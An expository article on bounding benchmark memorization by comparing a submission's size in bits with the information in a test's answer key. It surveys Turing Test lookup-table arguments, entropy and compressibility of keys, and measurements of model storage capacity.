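# Bounding memorization by comparing a submission's size with the information in the test answers

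## The argument that a small program cannot be a table of answers

A size bound on memorization relies on the fact that a program too small to hold the answers to a test cannot have earned its score by storing them. It addresses an old worry about tests of software and machine learning models. A program with a high score may be able to do the task, in which case it should also do well on new questions of the same kind. But it may instead contain the answers to the test questions, and then its score is no guide to how it would do on new ones. Evaluators can check by writing new questions, if they have the time and the material. To use a size bound, they need to know only how many bits the program can hold and how many bits its score would require if it came from stored answers.

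### Terms

A *submission* is everything an entrant hands in to run on the test: code, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), data files and settings. If a 200-line script loads a 2 MB file of weights, the submission includes both the script and the file. The *answer key* is the list of correct answers the evaluator uses to score the submission, such as "B, D, A, A, C" for a five-question quiz.

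A *bit* is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. One toss of a fair coin takes one bit to record, and a file of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits. *Entropy* is the average number of bits needed to record an answer drawn from a known distribution. With four equally likely options, the entropy is 2 bits per answer. If nine answers in ten are "no" and the rest are "yes", the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits per answer, because a good code can record long runs of "no" in few bits.

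Entropy is a property of a process that generates answers, while *description length* is a property of a single object. Description length is the number of bits in a description from which someone can rebuild the object exactly. A million zeros take a million characters to write out, but the phrase "a million zeros" describes them in fifteen. An object's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. This length is tiny for a million zeros but almost always close to a million bits for the record of a million coin tosses.

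A *lookup table* is a program that returns a stored answer to each question instead of computing it. For example, it might store "Paris" as the answer to "capital of France".

### The argument in premises

1. The submission holds at most L bits.
2. Reproducing the answer key from storage takes at least B bits.
3. L is less than B.
4. Therefore the submission does not store the answer key in full.

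This follows from counting. Three bits have eight possible settings, so three-bit submissions can produce at most eight different answer keys, but four yes/no questions have sixteen possible keys. If coin tosses determine the answers to 1,000 yes/no questions, the key takes 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. At most one in 2²⁰⁰ of the possible keys has a 100-byte program that prints it. A score below 100 percent lowers B, but determining by how much requires a formal derivation.

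Premise 1 fails when the submission uses information that isn't counted in its measured size. For example, a ten-line script can fetch the answers over a network, however many there are. Such information is called *side information*, and it can also come from a software library, a base model or earlier items of the test.

Objections about compressibility concern premise 2. If the correct options run A, B, C, D, A, B, C, D through a thousand questions, one line of code reproduces the key. Patterns can also link the answers to the questions. If the longest option is usually right, a submission can infer much of the key from the question text, which it receives at test time and need not store. An evaluator who overlooks such patterns sets B too high and clears a submission that did store the answers. Running a compression program on the key gives only an upper bound on B, but premise 2 needs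 a lower bound.

Premise 3 can be checked by arithmetic, and it is usually false for large models. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up two gigabytes, enough to hold 16 million copies of the 125-byte key. When the premise is false, we can't conclude anything from the argument about what the network stores.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion in line 4 only rules out storing the answers "in full". A submission with no room for 1,000 answers may have room for 300 (*partial memorization*). A genuine predictor may also carry a small *correction table*, which lists the items it would otherwise get wrong, with their right answers.

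### Machines that store every conversation

The comparison between a program's size and its stock of answers predates machine learning benchmarks and grew out of a dispute about the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, traces one side of the dispute to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. They observed that someone could in principle design a machine with a stored reply to every possible input, and that it would pass the test without doing anything people ordinarily call thinking.

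The philosopher Ned Block worked this idea out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He limited the test to an hour, which makes the set of possible typed conversations finite. He imagined a large team of programmers listing every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible, perhaps by writing down what one particular person would reply. The machine needs almost no program. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out the next line. When the judge answers, it narrows the search to conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on until the hour is up. Block wrote that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since any intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers. He concluded that sensible behaviour is not sufficient for intelligence, and that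 the way a system produces its answers matters too.

Block also estimated how many conversations his machine would have to store. He took the psychologist George Miller's estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences, assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. The table can be made smaller by storing shared openings once in a tree, limiting the test to the 850 words of Basic English, or requiring the machine to do only as well as a bored and inattentive human. Block conceded that such tricks only postpone the explosion, because the whole point of the machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence". Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, later made a more careful count. He limited the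 judge to messages of 500 characters, made up mostly of 10,000 common words, and still arrived at roughly 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages per turn and more than 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ positions in a conversation of fifty exchanges.

*Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, a 2009 paper by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, replaces conversation, which is hard to count, with addition. In his Summation Room, a person who cannot add receives a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers and has to hand back the sum. Book A is a pure lookup table. The person uses the first number to choose one of ten billion chapters, the second to choose one of ten billion sections in that chapter, and so on through all twenty numbers to reach a printed answer of at most twelve digits. The book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries.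 A book with 10²⁰ entries, which he took to be the largest anyone could build in 2009, would cover a random sheet with probability 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

Book B does the same job and is no bigger than a pamphlet. It has a 10 × 10 grid of single-digit sums and four short procedures for using it. The first adds two digits, the second adds a digit to a three-digit number, the third adds a column of twenty digits, and the fourth adds all ten columns from right to left with carrying. Book B is therefore a short description of Book A. The table in Book A has 10²⁰⁰ entries, but its Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few pages of rules. Any small program that gets every entry in a huge table right must be a short description of that table.

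Levesque also makes a stronger but less well-supported claim, that anyone who follows a book small enough to exist is really adding. The count excludes Book A, but he infers addition by elimination, because he sees no alternative to lookup except taking the numbers apart, working on the pieces and putting the results together. He also describes a hybrid, Book C, whose reader works down the sheet by repeatedly consulting a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. Levesque counts this as addition too, in base ten billion. Yet if the task were to add just one pair, the same device would be a physically possible lookup table, and he would not say that its user knew how to add. So a large table inside a program does not prove cheating, and whether a table can do the whole job depends on how many different inputs the test allows.

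Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, put the point in terms of how the time and memory that a problem requires grow with its size. Suppose that two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one of them decides that the other is conscious. A table that lists every possible history up to that length, each with the next reply, is finite, so a program that passes the Turing Test exists in the mathematical sense. But the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Anyone who thinks that computers cannot pass must therefore claim that every program that passes needs exponential resources, and Aaronson saw little hope of proving that. Counting the possible histories gives a minimum size for the table, but not for a program that computes its replies.

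Aaronson also discusses a reply to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man produces fluent Chinese from a rule book without understanding a word. Critics argued that a compact program that passed the test would have to represent abstract concepts and have some capacity to learn and reason, because nothing else could explain its small size. Aaronson calls this argument extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. A size bound doesn't depend on the argument, because the bound rules out only that the program is a table.

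### The physical limit on a conversation table

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, estimates how much information the universe could store, to find how long a conversation must last before no table in the universe could contain the replies it needs. The estimate starts from the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Storing information at any finer scale would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. One bit per cube with sides of that length gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that can affect any one place has a volume below 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could store fewer than 10¹⁸⁴ bits. Shieber rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰.

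A table that covers all conversations of n bits needs at least 2ⁿ bits. If the universe can hold at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, n cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of that number, or roughly 670. English carries about one bit per character and five per word, so 670 bits is some 140 words, or less than a minute of talk at 200 words a minute. Because the limit grows with the logarithm of the storage available, a universe that could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would raise it only to about 800 words, or four minutes.

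Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the estimate. Let αr³ be the number of bits in a spherical store of radius r, and β the rate of speech in bits per second. The longest test that the table can pass is then

t = log₂(αr³) / β

with β equal to 16.7 at the speaking rate above. The store also has to answer in time, so any part of it too distant for light to arrive during the test is useless. Work on quantum gravity lowers the figure again, because it ties the information that a region can hold to its surface area instead of its volume.

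| Storage available to the table | Longest test (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Whole accessible universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 |
| Only what light can reach during the test, same density | 27.1 |
| Only what light can reach during the test, surface-area limit | 18.1 |
| Sphere of one-mile radius, one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 |
| Sphere of one-mile radius, 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 |

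The last row allows about nineteen words. Shieber concludes that limits this short are incompatible with the very notion of a Turing Test.

Block anticipated this objection in 1981, writing, "My argument requires only that the machine be logically possible." He was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition even if nobody could build it. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that the tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that the surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides. He agrees with Block on the logical point but asks for something slightly weaker than logical proof, namely that under modest assumptions about physics a machine that passes is not a table. The two positions are compatible, but Shieber's is the useful one for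 judging a submission, because a submission is a file on a physical disk.

McDermott also disagrees with Block on another point, arguing that a giant table could be an optimized form of an intelligent program, produced by automatic transformation, and that nobody could then justifiably dismiss it as mindless. The argument from a size bound does not depend on whether he is right. McDermott also mentions a proposal close to the modern practice. Dowe and Hajek suggested in 1997 and 1998 that a program taking the Turing Test should have to be of reasonable size, so that it must compress information about the world.

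### From all possible inputs to a fixed list

These calculations all depend on the number of possible inputs. A benchmark normally has a short, fixed list of questions, so a table of its answers needs far less storage. Shieber observes that the storage needed for replies to a fixed sample grows in proportion to the sample's length, while the storage needed for any fixed fraction of all possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the inputs.

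In the Summation Room, Book A is impossible because any of 10²⁰⁰ sheets might arrive. But an exam of 1,000 particular sheets has only 1,000 answers of at most twelve digits each, which fit into about five kilobytes. An entrant who knew the sheets in advance could store those answers in exam order and leave out the grid and the procedures.

Shieber's argument therefore needs a judge whose questions the builders could not foresee. He calculates that a machine that can handle no more than half of all possible conversations has about one chance in 500 of handling three quarters of a random hundred, and about one in 10²⁷ of handling three quarters of a random thousand. A good result on a random sample is thus strong evidence that the machine can handle more than half of all possible conversations, and a table for even half of them is nearly as impossible as a table for all of them. If the entrant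 may have seen the questions in advance, a good result no longer supports this conclusion.

The margin is also smaller with a fixed list. A conversation table exceeds any real machine by so many orders of magnitude that nobody has to measure the machine. With a fixed list, B may be a few kilobytes and L may be just below it or far above it, so the result depends on how carefully both are measured.

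Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, state the argument in a form that suits a fixed list of answers. They consider a model that fits the binary labels of n training examples after extracting b bits of information from the training set. The model may have memorized the labels if b is at least n, but if b is less than n, "the model cannot have memorised the training labels" and must have used structure it found in the examples. They offer this as the intuition behind a theorem that, for large n, limits the average error on new data to roughly the information content of the solutions divided by n.

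Bernstein and Yue's labels are training labels, which the model receives by design; an evaluator worried about a leaked test would replace them with the answer key. Their b is also harder to observe than file size. It measures the information the model took from the data, and they stress that the number of weights is usually a bad proxy for it. Using the file size L instead is safe, since a file of L bits cannot carry more than L bits from any source. But a network that took 500 bits from the test may occupy gigabytes, and premise 3 then fails even though the network memorized almost nothing. "Structure" is also a broad term. If every label on the list happens to be "yes", a model can fit all n of them with a single bit, which is no evidence that it can do the task.

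## How much information an answer key contains

An evaluator who needs a value for B can start by counting the keys the test could have had. If a test has n items and each has K equally likely answers, there are Kⁿ possible keys, and picking out one of them takes

log₂(Kⁿ) = n · log₂(K) bits.

A four-option question adds 2 bits to the answer key, a five-option question adds 2.32, and a choice among 1,000 classes adds 9.97. If the number of options varies, the evaluator adds up the base-2 logarithm of each item's option count. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare exam questions, has 2,657 items with five options and roughly 10,000 with four. The five-option items contribute about 6,200 bits and the four-option items about 20,000, so the key is about 3.3 kilobytes.

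### The keys of some well-known tests

Published question counts for the same test don't always agree. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the multiple-choice test MMLU, gives 14,079 test questions across 57 subjects. The counts by field in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) add up to 14,042. The difference of 37 questions changes the information in MMLU's answer key by only 74 bits, but it would matter more for a smaller test. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), so 37 questions would be nearly a fifth of it.

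Each answer on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, is an integer from 0 to 999, with no options to choose from. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses all 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 contests. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 small colour pictures in ten classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes.

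| Test | Items | Answers per item | Key in bits | Key in bytes | 16-bit weights with as many bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4 | 396 | 50 | 25 |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 60 | 1,000 | 598 | 75 | 38 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 4 | 28,084 | 3,511 | 1,756 |
| CIFAR-10 test set | 10,000 | 10 | 33,219 | 4,152 | 2,077 |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 1,000 | 498,289 | 62,286 | 31,144 |

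The last column is simple division, and a trained network may need more weights than that to store the key. File size is also an unreliable measure of the information in a key. The binary version of CIFAR-10 uses a whole byte for each label, or 80,000 bits for the test set, more than twice the count in the table.

The information in free-form answers is harder to measure because nobody has a list of all the possible answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 expert-written questions, of which 24 percent offer five or more options and the rest call for a short exact answer. The answers to the 600 multiple-choice questions contain at least about 1,400 bits, at 2.32 bits or more each.

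For the other 1,900 answers, we can borrow a typical length from QuestBench, a benchmark that grew out of a course. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) reports that QuestBench answers average 29.3 characters. At that length, 1,900 answers fill 56 kB at one byte per character, or 7 kB at one bit per character, the usual rate for English prose. Names and numbers are less predictable than prose, so the true figure for answers of this length probably lies between the two. The storage for a whole key depends on the mean length, which a few long lists raise above the median of 11 characters. Phan and colleagues use a language model as a judge and have it accept equivalent forms of an answer, so an entrant could store the shortest accepted form.

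The five keys in the table total about 70 kB. A network with a billion 16-bit weights could hold more than 30,000 copies of the largest, the ImageNet key. The GPQA Diamond key fits into 66 characters of a 64-symbol alphabet, which is less than a line of code. A size bound therefore can't rule out memorization by any modern language model on tests like these. It can work only for very small submissions or much larger keys, and when the margin is measured in bytes, the evaluator also has to check that the count doesn't overstate the key's size.

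### How a key can be smaller than the count

The formula n · log₂(K) is exact only if all answers are equally likely and no answer gives a clue to any other. When some answers are more frequent, the average cost per item falls to the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of items whose correct answer is i. Take a screening test with 1,000 scans, ten of which show a tumour. The count gives 1,000 bits. With shares of 0.01 and 0.99 the entropy is 0.081 bits per scan, so about 81 bits, or ten bytes, are enough.

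Correct answers in multiple-choice exams are usually spread much more evenly. In *HEAD-QA v2* the correct answer is slightly less often in the first and last positions, a known habit of examiners. In MMLU, later letters are correct more often: A in 22.9 percent of items, B in 24.7, C in 25.5 and D in 26.9, according to *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. That gives an entropy of 1.998 bits per item and makes the whole key about 34 bits smaller than it would be with an even split. Even in the social science questions, where D is correct 31.1 percent of the time, the entropy is 1.986 bits per item.

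To exploit the skew, an entrant must also record the frequencies. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) cites a standard estimate of ½ · log₂(n) bits for each fitted number. For MMLU, this is about 21 bits in total, because three frequencies determine the fourth. After subtracting those bits, exploiting the skew saves less than two bytes.

An entrant who knows that every CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images can also rule out any key with different class totals. That leaves 10,000!/(1,000!)¹⁰ possible keys, and the base-2 logarithm of this number is 33,164 bits, 55 fewer than in the table. For ImageNet, which has 50 validation images in each class, the reduction is about 4,100 bits, or half a kilobyte.

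The order of the items can matter far more. Suppose an evaluation script reads the ImageNet images class by class, in numerical order. Counting from zero, the class of image number i is then i/50, rounded down, so one line of code can replace the 62 kB answer key. If the classes differ in size, the entrant also has to store where each one ends. For ten classes in 10,000 images, that takes nine boundaries of at most 13.3 bits each, or about 120 bits in total. The entropy formula doesn't reflect this saving because it uses only the class frequencies, which sorting doesn't change. The method works only if the submission has access to each item's position, for instance because it receives the whole test as one file or keeps a running count.

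Repeated answers have a similar effect. If a test-maker writes five versions of each of 200 four-option questions, keeping the options in the same order and the five versions next to each other, the count for the 1,000 items is 2,000 bits, but there are only 400 bits of separate answers. With free-form answers, the entrant can store each distinct answer once. If the answers to 1,000 geography questions all come from a list of 50 countries with eight-letter names, the written-out key takes 8,000 bytes. The list takes 400 bytes, and 1,000 pointers into it take 5.64 bits each, for a total of about 1,100 bytes.

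A key can also look random and still have a very short description. Suppose a test-maker uses a pseudorandom generator to draw 10,000 labels from four options, starting from a published 32-bit *seed*, the number that sets the generator's initial state. The labels are evenly spread with no visible order, and counting two bits per label gives 20,000 bits. Yet anyone can reproduce them from the seed and the generator's code, which takes only a line or two of code if the generator is in a standard library. Keeping the seed secret only partly helps, because an entrant with a leaked copy of the key can try all four billion or so 32-bit seeds until one reproduces it. A 128-bit seed makes that search infeasible, but the short description still exists.

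Storing a number as text often takes more bits than its range requires. A three-digit AIME answer takes 24 bits as text but only 9.97 bits as a choice among 1,000 integers. The submission doesn't have to store the range if the prompt gives it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, includes an AIME 2026 prompt that specifies an integer answer between 0 and 999.

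The plausible range may be narrower still. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a small bone in hummingbirds supports. If only the numbers from one to eight are plausible, the answer takes 3 bits. A tolerant grader also reduces the information needed. An official answer with twelve digits appears to take 40 bits, but if the grader accepts anything within 1 percent, about 345 stored values cover the range from 1 to 1,000, so 8.4 bits are enough.

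### Why nobody can certify that a key is incompressible

Evaluators can correct B for every pattern they think of, but they can't show that there are no others. A compression program gives only an upper bound, which may be far above the length of the shortest description. A general-purpose compressor would leave the labels from the 32-bit seed at about 20,000 bits, because it doesn't search for seeds.

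A better compressor can't solve the problem in general, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Nannen (2010) explains why in *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length*. To prove that a program is the shortest one that prints the key, we would have to rule out every shorter program. We can dismiss those that stop after printing something else. Others are still running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever stop. A search may lower the estimate by finding a shorter program, but it can't in general prove that the estimate has reached its minimum.

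*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Overfitting and Underfitting* (Bashir, Montañez and colleagues, 2020) defines the complexity of a labelled dataset as the length of the shortest program that maps every input to its label or the number of bits in the uncompressed dataset, whichever is smaller. This definition meets the same obstacle, because only the uncompressed size is computable. By this definition, a model has overfitted if it has taken more bits from the dataset than the uncompressed size, but below that size there is no general way to decide. This test doesn't help with a size bound, which applies only to submissions smaller than the key.

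A counting argument shows that most keys can't be shortened by much. There are 2ᵐ strings of m bits. A description that saves at least c bits is at most m − c bits long, and there are only 2ᵐ⁻ᶜ⁺¹ − 1 strings that short, including the empty one. Each describes at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ⁻¹ can be shortened by c bits or more. The GPQA Diamond key has 396 bits. Fewer than one in 2³⁹ possible keys of that length, or about one in 550 billion, have a description of 356 bits or less.

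This statement is about the set of all possible keys, and it applies to a particular key only if someone drew that key at random, with every key equally likely. People who write tests rarely do that. They sort items, balance classes and reuse questions, all of which make the rare compressible keys more likely. With the 32-bit seed, the generator can produce at most 2³² of the 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible keys, so every key it produces is one of the rare compressible keys. An evaluator who wants the guarantee has to use a physical source of randomness, such as coin tosses, to decide the answers or the positions of the correct options.

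### The key by itself and the key given the questions

If the position of the correct option is chosen uniformly at random, the key by itself almost certainly takes close to 2 bits per four-option question. But a submission also receives the questions as input. The *conditional description length* of the key is the number of bits still needed to specify it given the questions. Nannen defines the conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(s|a) as the length of the shortest program that outputs s when the string a is available as input. Here s is the key and a is the full set of questions.

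An honest predictor exploits the gap between the two quantities. In the exam made from Levesque's Summation Room, anyone who has the sheets can replace the five kilobytes of answers with a short set of rules for addition. The same rules would work for a million sheets.

A gap can also come from a flaw in the test. Suppose that the longest of four options is correct in 60 percent of the questions, and that the other three share the remaining 40 percent equally. Recording whether the longest option is correct takes an average of 0.97 bits per question. When it isn't, recording which of the other three is correct takes another 1.58 bits. The total averages 1.60 bits per question instead of 2, and this saving requires no knowledge of the subject. Shuffling the options doesn't remove the flaw, because the longest option can be identified in any position.

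For a size bound, B must be the length of the shortest description of the answer key alone. A submission that scores perfectly and is smaller than B must have worked out some of the answers from the questions, either by competence or by a trick such as choosing long options. The key's conditional description length given the questions can't serve as B, because no submission with a perfect score can be smaller than that. An imperfect score lowers both limits.

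Blier and Ollivier estimated the size of the gap in 2018 for two sets of images. In their set-up, Alice has the images and their labels, Bob has only the images, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. They used 60,000 labels from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 50,000 from CIFAR-10, all from the training sets rather than the test sets. If Alice ignores the images, she needs n · log₂(10) bits for n labels. She can do better only by using the information the images contain about the labels, which saves at most H(y) − H(y|x) bits on average, the entropy of the labels minus their entropy once the images are known.

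Alice can use a trained neural network to predict the labels, but then Bob needs the network too. For MNIST, sending its weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers takes over 8.6 million bits, more than 40 times as many as sending the labels uncompressed. A *variational* code sends the weights with limited precision, which Alice tunes to keep the total number of bits for weights and labels low. In a *prequential* code, Alice sends the first few labels uncompressed, and she and Bob each train the same network on them with the same random seed, so she doesn't need to send the weights. She then uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch, so that a label to which the network gives a high probability takes very few bits. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the process until Alice has sent every label.

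| Code | MNIST labels (thousand bits) | CIFAR-10 labels (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the images | 199 | 166 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The prequential code needs 0.07 bits per label for MNIST and 0.9 for CIFAR-10, compared with 3.32 without the images. The early labels take more bits because the network has had few examples to learn from. One of the CIFAR-10 networks needed 5,000 labels before the running total fell below the number of bits needed to send them uncompressed. On a test with a few hundred items, a network that learned only from the answer key might never reach that point, so any real saving would have to come from what it had learned from other data.

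In another experiment, Blier and Ollivier replaced the MNIST labels with random ones. With ordinary training, their network of three hidden layers could fit the random labels, so its accuracy on the training images would not show that it had learned nothing about digits. The code length did show this, because under variational training it settled at the level of random guessing, and the weights held no information about the random labels. With the true labels, the code length fell well below that level, and about half of it was information in the weights.

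Random labels can almost never be compressed much. If someone draws n labels uniformly at random from K classes, then with probability at least 1 − 2^(−δ) every description of them takes at least n · log₂(K) − δ − 1 bits, even if it uses the images. For 60,000 labels in ten classes and δ = 30, the minimum is about 199,285 bits, with a chance of about one in a billion that the draw is an exception. Because the images barely shorten the description, a submission that reproduces all the labels must have stored them.

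The figures for the true labels are upper bounds, and a better learner could lower them. They also leave out what Alice and Bob agreed on in advance, including the network's design, the training procedure and the software that runs it. The 4.10 thousand bits for MNIST are 512 bytes, but a complete program that trained the network and decoded the labels would be much larger.

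## How many bits a submission can hold

To use a size bound, an evaluator needs a number L that the information in the submission can't exceed. There are three common measures of size. The *parameter count* is the number of adjustable numbers in a model, and it limits the information only if the rules also limit the bits per parameter. The *file size after lossless compression* is the number of bits left after a program shortens the files in a way that can be reversed exactly. It is a safe value for L if it covers everything the submission uses. *Capacity* is the most bits of arbitrary data that researchers can make a model store, usually by training it on random data. It is a good guide to what ordinary training can store, but an entrant who deliberately writes answers into the file can store more.

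### One parameter can hold any answer key

The five-question quiz has the key B, D, A, A, C. If we write A as 00, B as 01, C as 10 and D as 11, the key becomes 0111000010. With a point in front, this is a binary fraction equal to 0.439453125 in decimal. To read the answers back, we multiply by four and look at the whole-number part. The first multiplication gives 1.7578125, and the 1 stands for B. Multiplying the remaining 0.7578125 by four gives 3.03125, and the 3 stands for D. Three more steps give A, A and C. A program with this number as its only parameter therefore scores 100 percent. A longer key only needs more digits, and the 396-bit key of GPQA Diamond needs 120 decimal digits.

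In 2018 Steven Piantadosi of the University of Rochester published a smoother version of this trick. Mother Jones, in *How to Draw an Elephant Using Trigonometry* (2018), reported that his equation has one adjustable number, θ, and fits any scatter plot if θ is precise enough. He demonstrated it with a scatter plot of an elephant.

Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, applied the same idea to sounds and images with the formula

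f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x is the position of a data point in the list (0, 1, 2 and so on), τ is the number of bits of precision for each point, and α is the only parameter. One value of α produces the outline of an animal, another produces a recording of a voice saying "Hello world", and others produce small colour pictures like those in CIFAR-10, each made of 3,072 numbers. The factor 2^(xτ) retrieves the data, because doubling a number moves its binary digits one place to the left, and xτ doublings bring the bits for point x to the front. The sine and arcsine turn this shifting into a smooth curve.

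The formula doesn't compress the data. Boué calculates that 1,000 points at 8 bits each require about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits of α. That is far more than a standard number format can hold, so he had to use software for arithmetic with very long numbers. The formula also can't predict points beyond the ones encoded in α.

A parameter in a standard 64-bit format can hold at most 64 bits, or 32 four-option answers. Multiplying the number of parameters by the bits per parameter therefore gives a valid limit on what their values can hold, but their positions can carry information too. Suppose an entrant reports 1,000 parameters because all but 1,000 of a network's million weights are zero. Even if those 1,000 weights all have the same value, the choice of which weights are nonzero can carry about 11,400 bits, enough for 5,700 four-option answers.

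### Counting the files

File size avoids these problems because a file has a definite number of bits, whatever they represent. Compressing the file can lower L. Suppose a network has a million 32-bit weights, which take up 4 MB, but the weights take only 16 different values. A compressor can list the 16 values once and replace each weight with a 4-bit pointer, for a total of about 500 kB. The original file can't contain more information than the compressed file and the decompressor together, so the evaluator can use their combined size as L.

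Missing a pattern in the submission is less dangerous than missing one in the answer key, because it makes L too high, which at worst leaves the evaluator unable to draw a conclusion. The decompressor must be a standard program that predates the test. Otherwise its size must count too, because an entrant could put the answers inside it.

Rounding the weights can lower L further. If a network still gives the same answer to every test question after its weights are rounded to 4 bits, the evaluator can use the size of the smaller file, because that file is a complete program for producing those answers. If some answers change, the evaluator has to use the rounded network's score.

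An honest count includes everything through which information about the test could reach the running program:

- All source code, including comments, constants and file names. Most systems allow file names of up to 255 bytes, so 300 empty files could hold all five of the answer keys tabulated earlier, about 70 kB, in their names alone.
- Any library that the entrant wrote or changed, or that appeared after the test did. A standard library that predates the test can stay out of the count.
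- The tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units (tokens) a language model processes. A vocabulary of 50,000 entries with an average of six bytes takes 300 kB, more than four times as much as the five keys.
- Random seeds and other settings, including any that the entrant types in when starting the program. An entrant who tries 1,024 seeds and keeps the one with the best score can gain up to 10 bits of information about the key from that choice.
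- Every file that the program downloads or reads while it runs. Blocking network access is usually simpler than counting downloads.
- The base model, if the submission is a modified version of an existing model. An evaluator may count only the information added on top of it if the base model can't already contain the answers.

### How much training can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training language models on random data. A model can predict ordinary text well because it has stored the text or because it has learned the language. To exclude the second explanation, they drew every token uniformly from a set of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. The sequences are independent, so a model can predict the training sequences better than chance only by storing information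 about them.

A language model assigns a probability p to every sequence, and a standard method called arithmetic coding can use the model to record the sequence in about −log₂(p) bits. A model that has stored nothing needs 704 bits for each random sequence. If training has raised the probability of one sequence to 1 in 16, that sequence takes only 4 bits, and the model must hold the other 700. For N sequences, the total is

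stored bits = 704 · N − Σ (−log₂ pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of sequence i.

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch, with one to eight layers and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each run lasted a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step and 16-bit weights. For each network, they varied the number of training sequences and repeated the run with five random seeds. The networks stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of stored bits levelled off, and the highest total for a network was its capacity.

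Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a network with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 per parameter. Individual networks ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones, the average rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

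These results are lower bounds on capacity because the networks learned by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error and may never reach the best possible setting. The researchers tracked the progress of one network and found that storage of the two largest datasets was still incomplete when training ended. They expected it to rise with more training. The largest network in the capacity experiments had 20 million parameters, so applying 3.6 bits per parameter to a model with billions is an extrapolation.

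### Why other studies get different figures

Morris and colleagues compare their result with an earlier estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who found in 2024 that language models store about 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li used synthetic facts instead of random tokens and counted factual knowledge, whereas Morris and colleagues count every bit that a model saves in encoding its training data. Part of the difference between the estimates may therefore come from what each study counted.

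*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with capacity rising by 0.785 bits for each additional parameter. Song and Ye were studying *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones, and they needed to know how much their networks could memorize. They used tiny networks of about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 9,300 examples. Each example had four random tokens as input and one random label, which was drawn from 115 possibilities and therefore held 6.85 bits.

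The training method probably accounts for much of the gap. Song and Ye used strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. Both make memorization harder. They also stopped a run once 100 passes through the data had brought no clear improvement. Their formula also subtracts bits for labels that the network confidently gets wrong. Their capacity runs didn't vary these settings, so the contribution of each is unknown.

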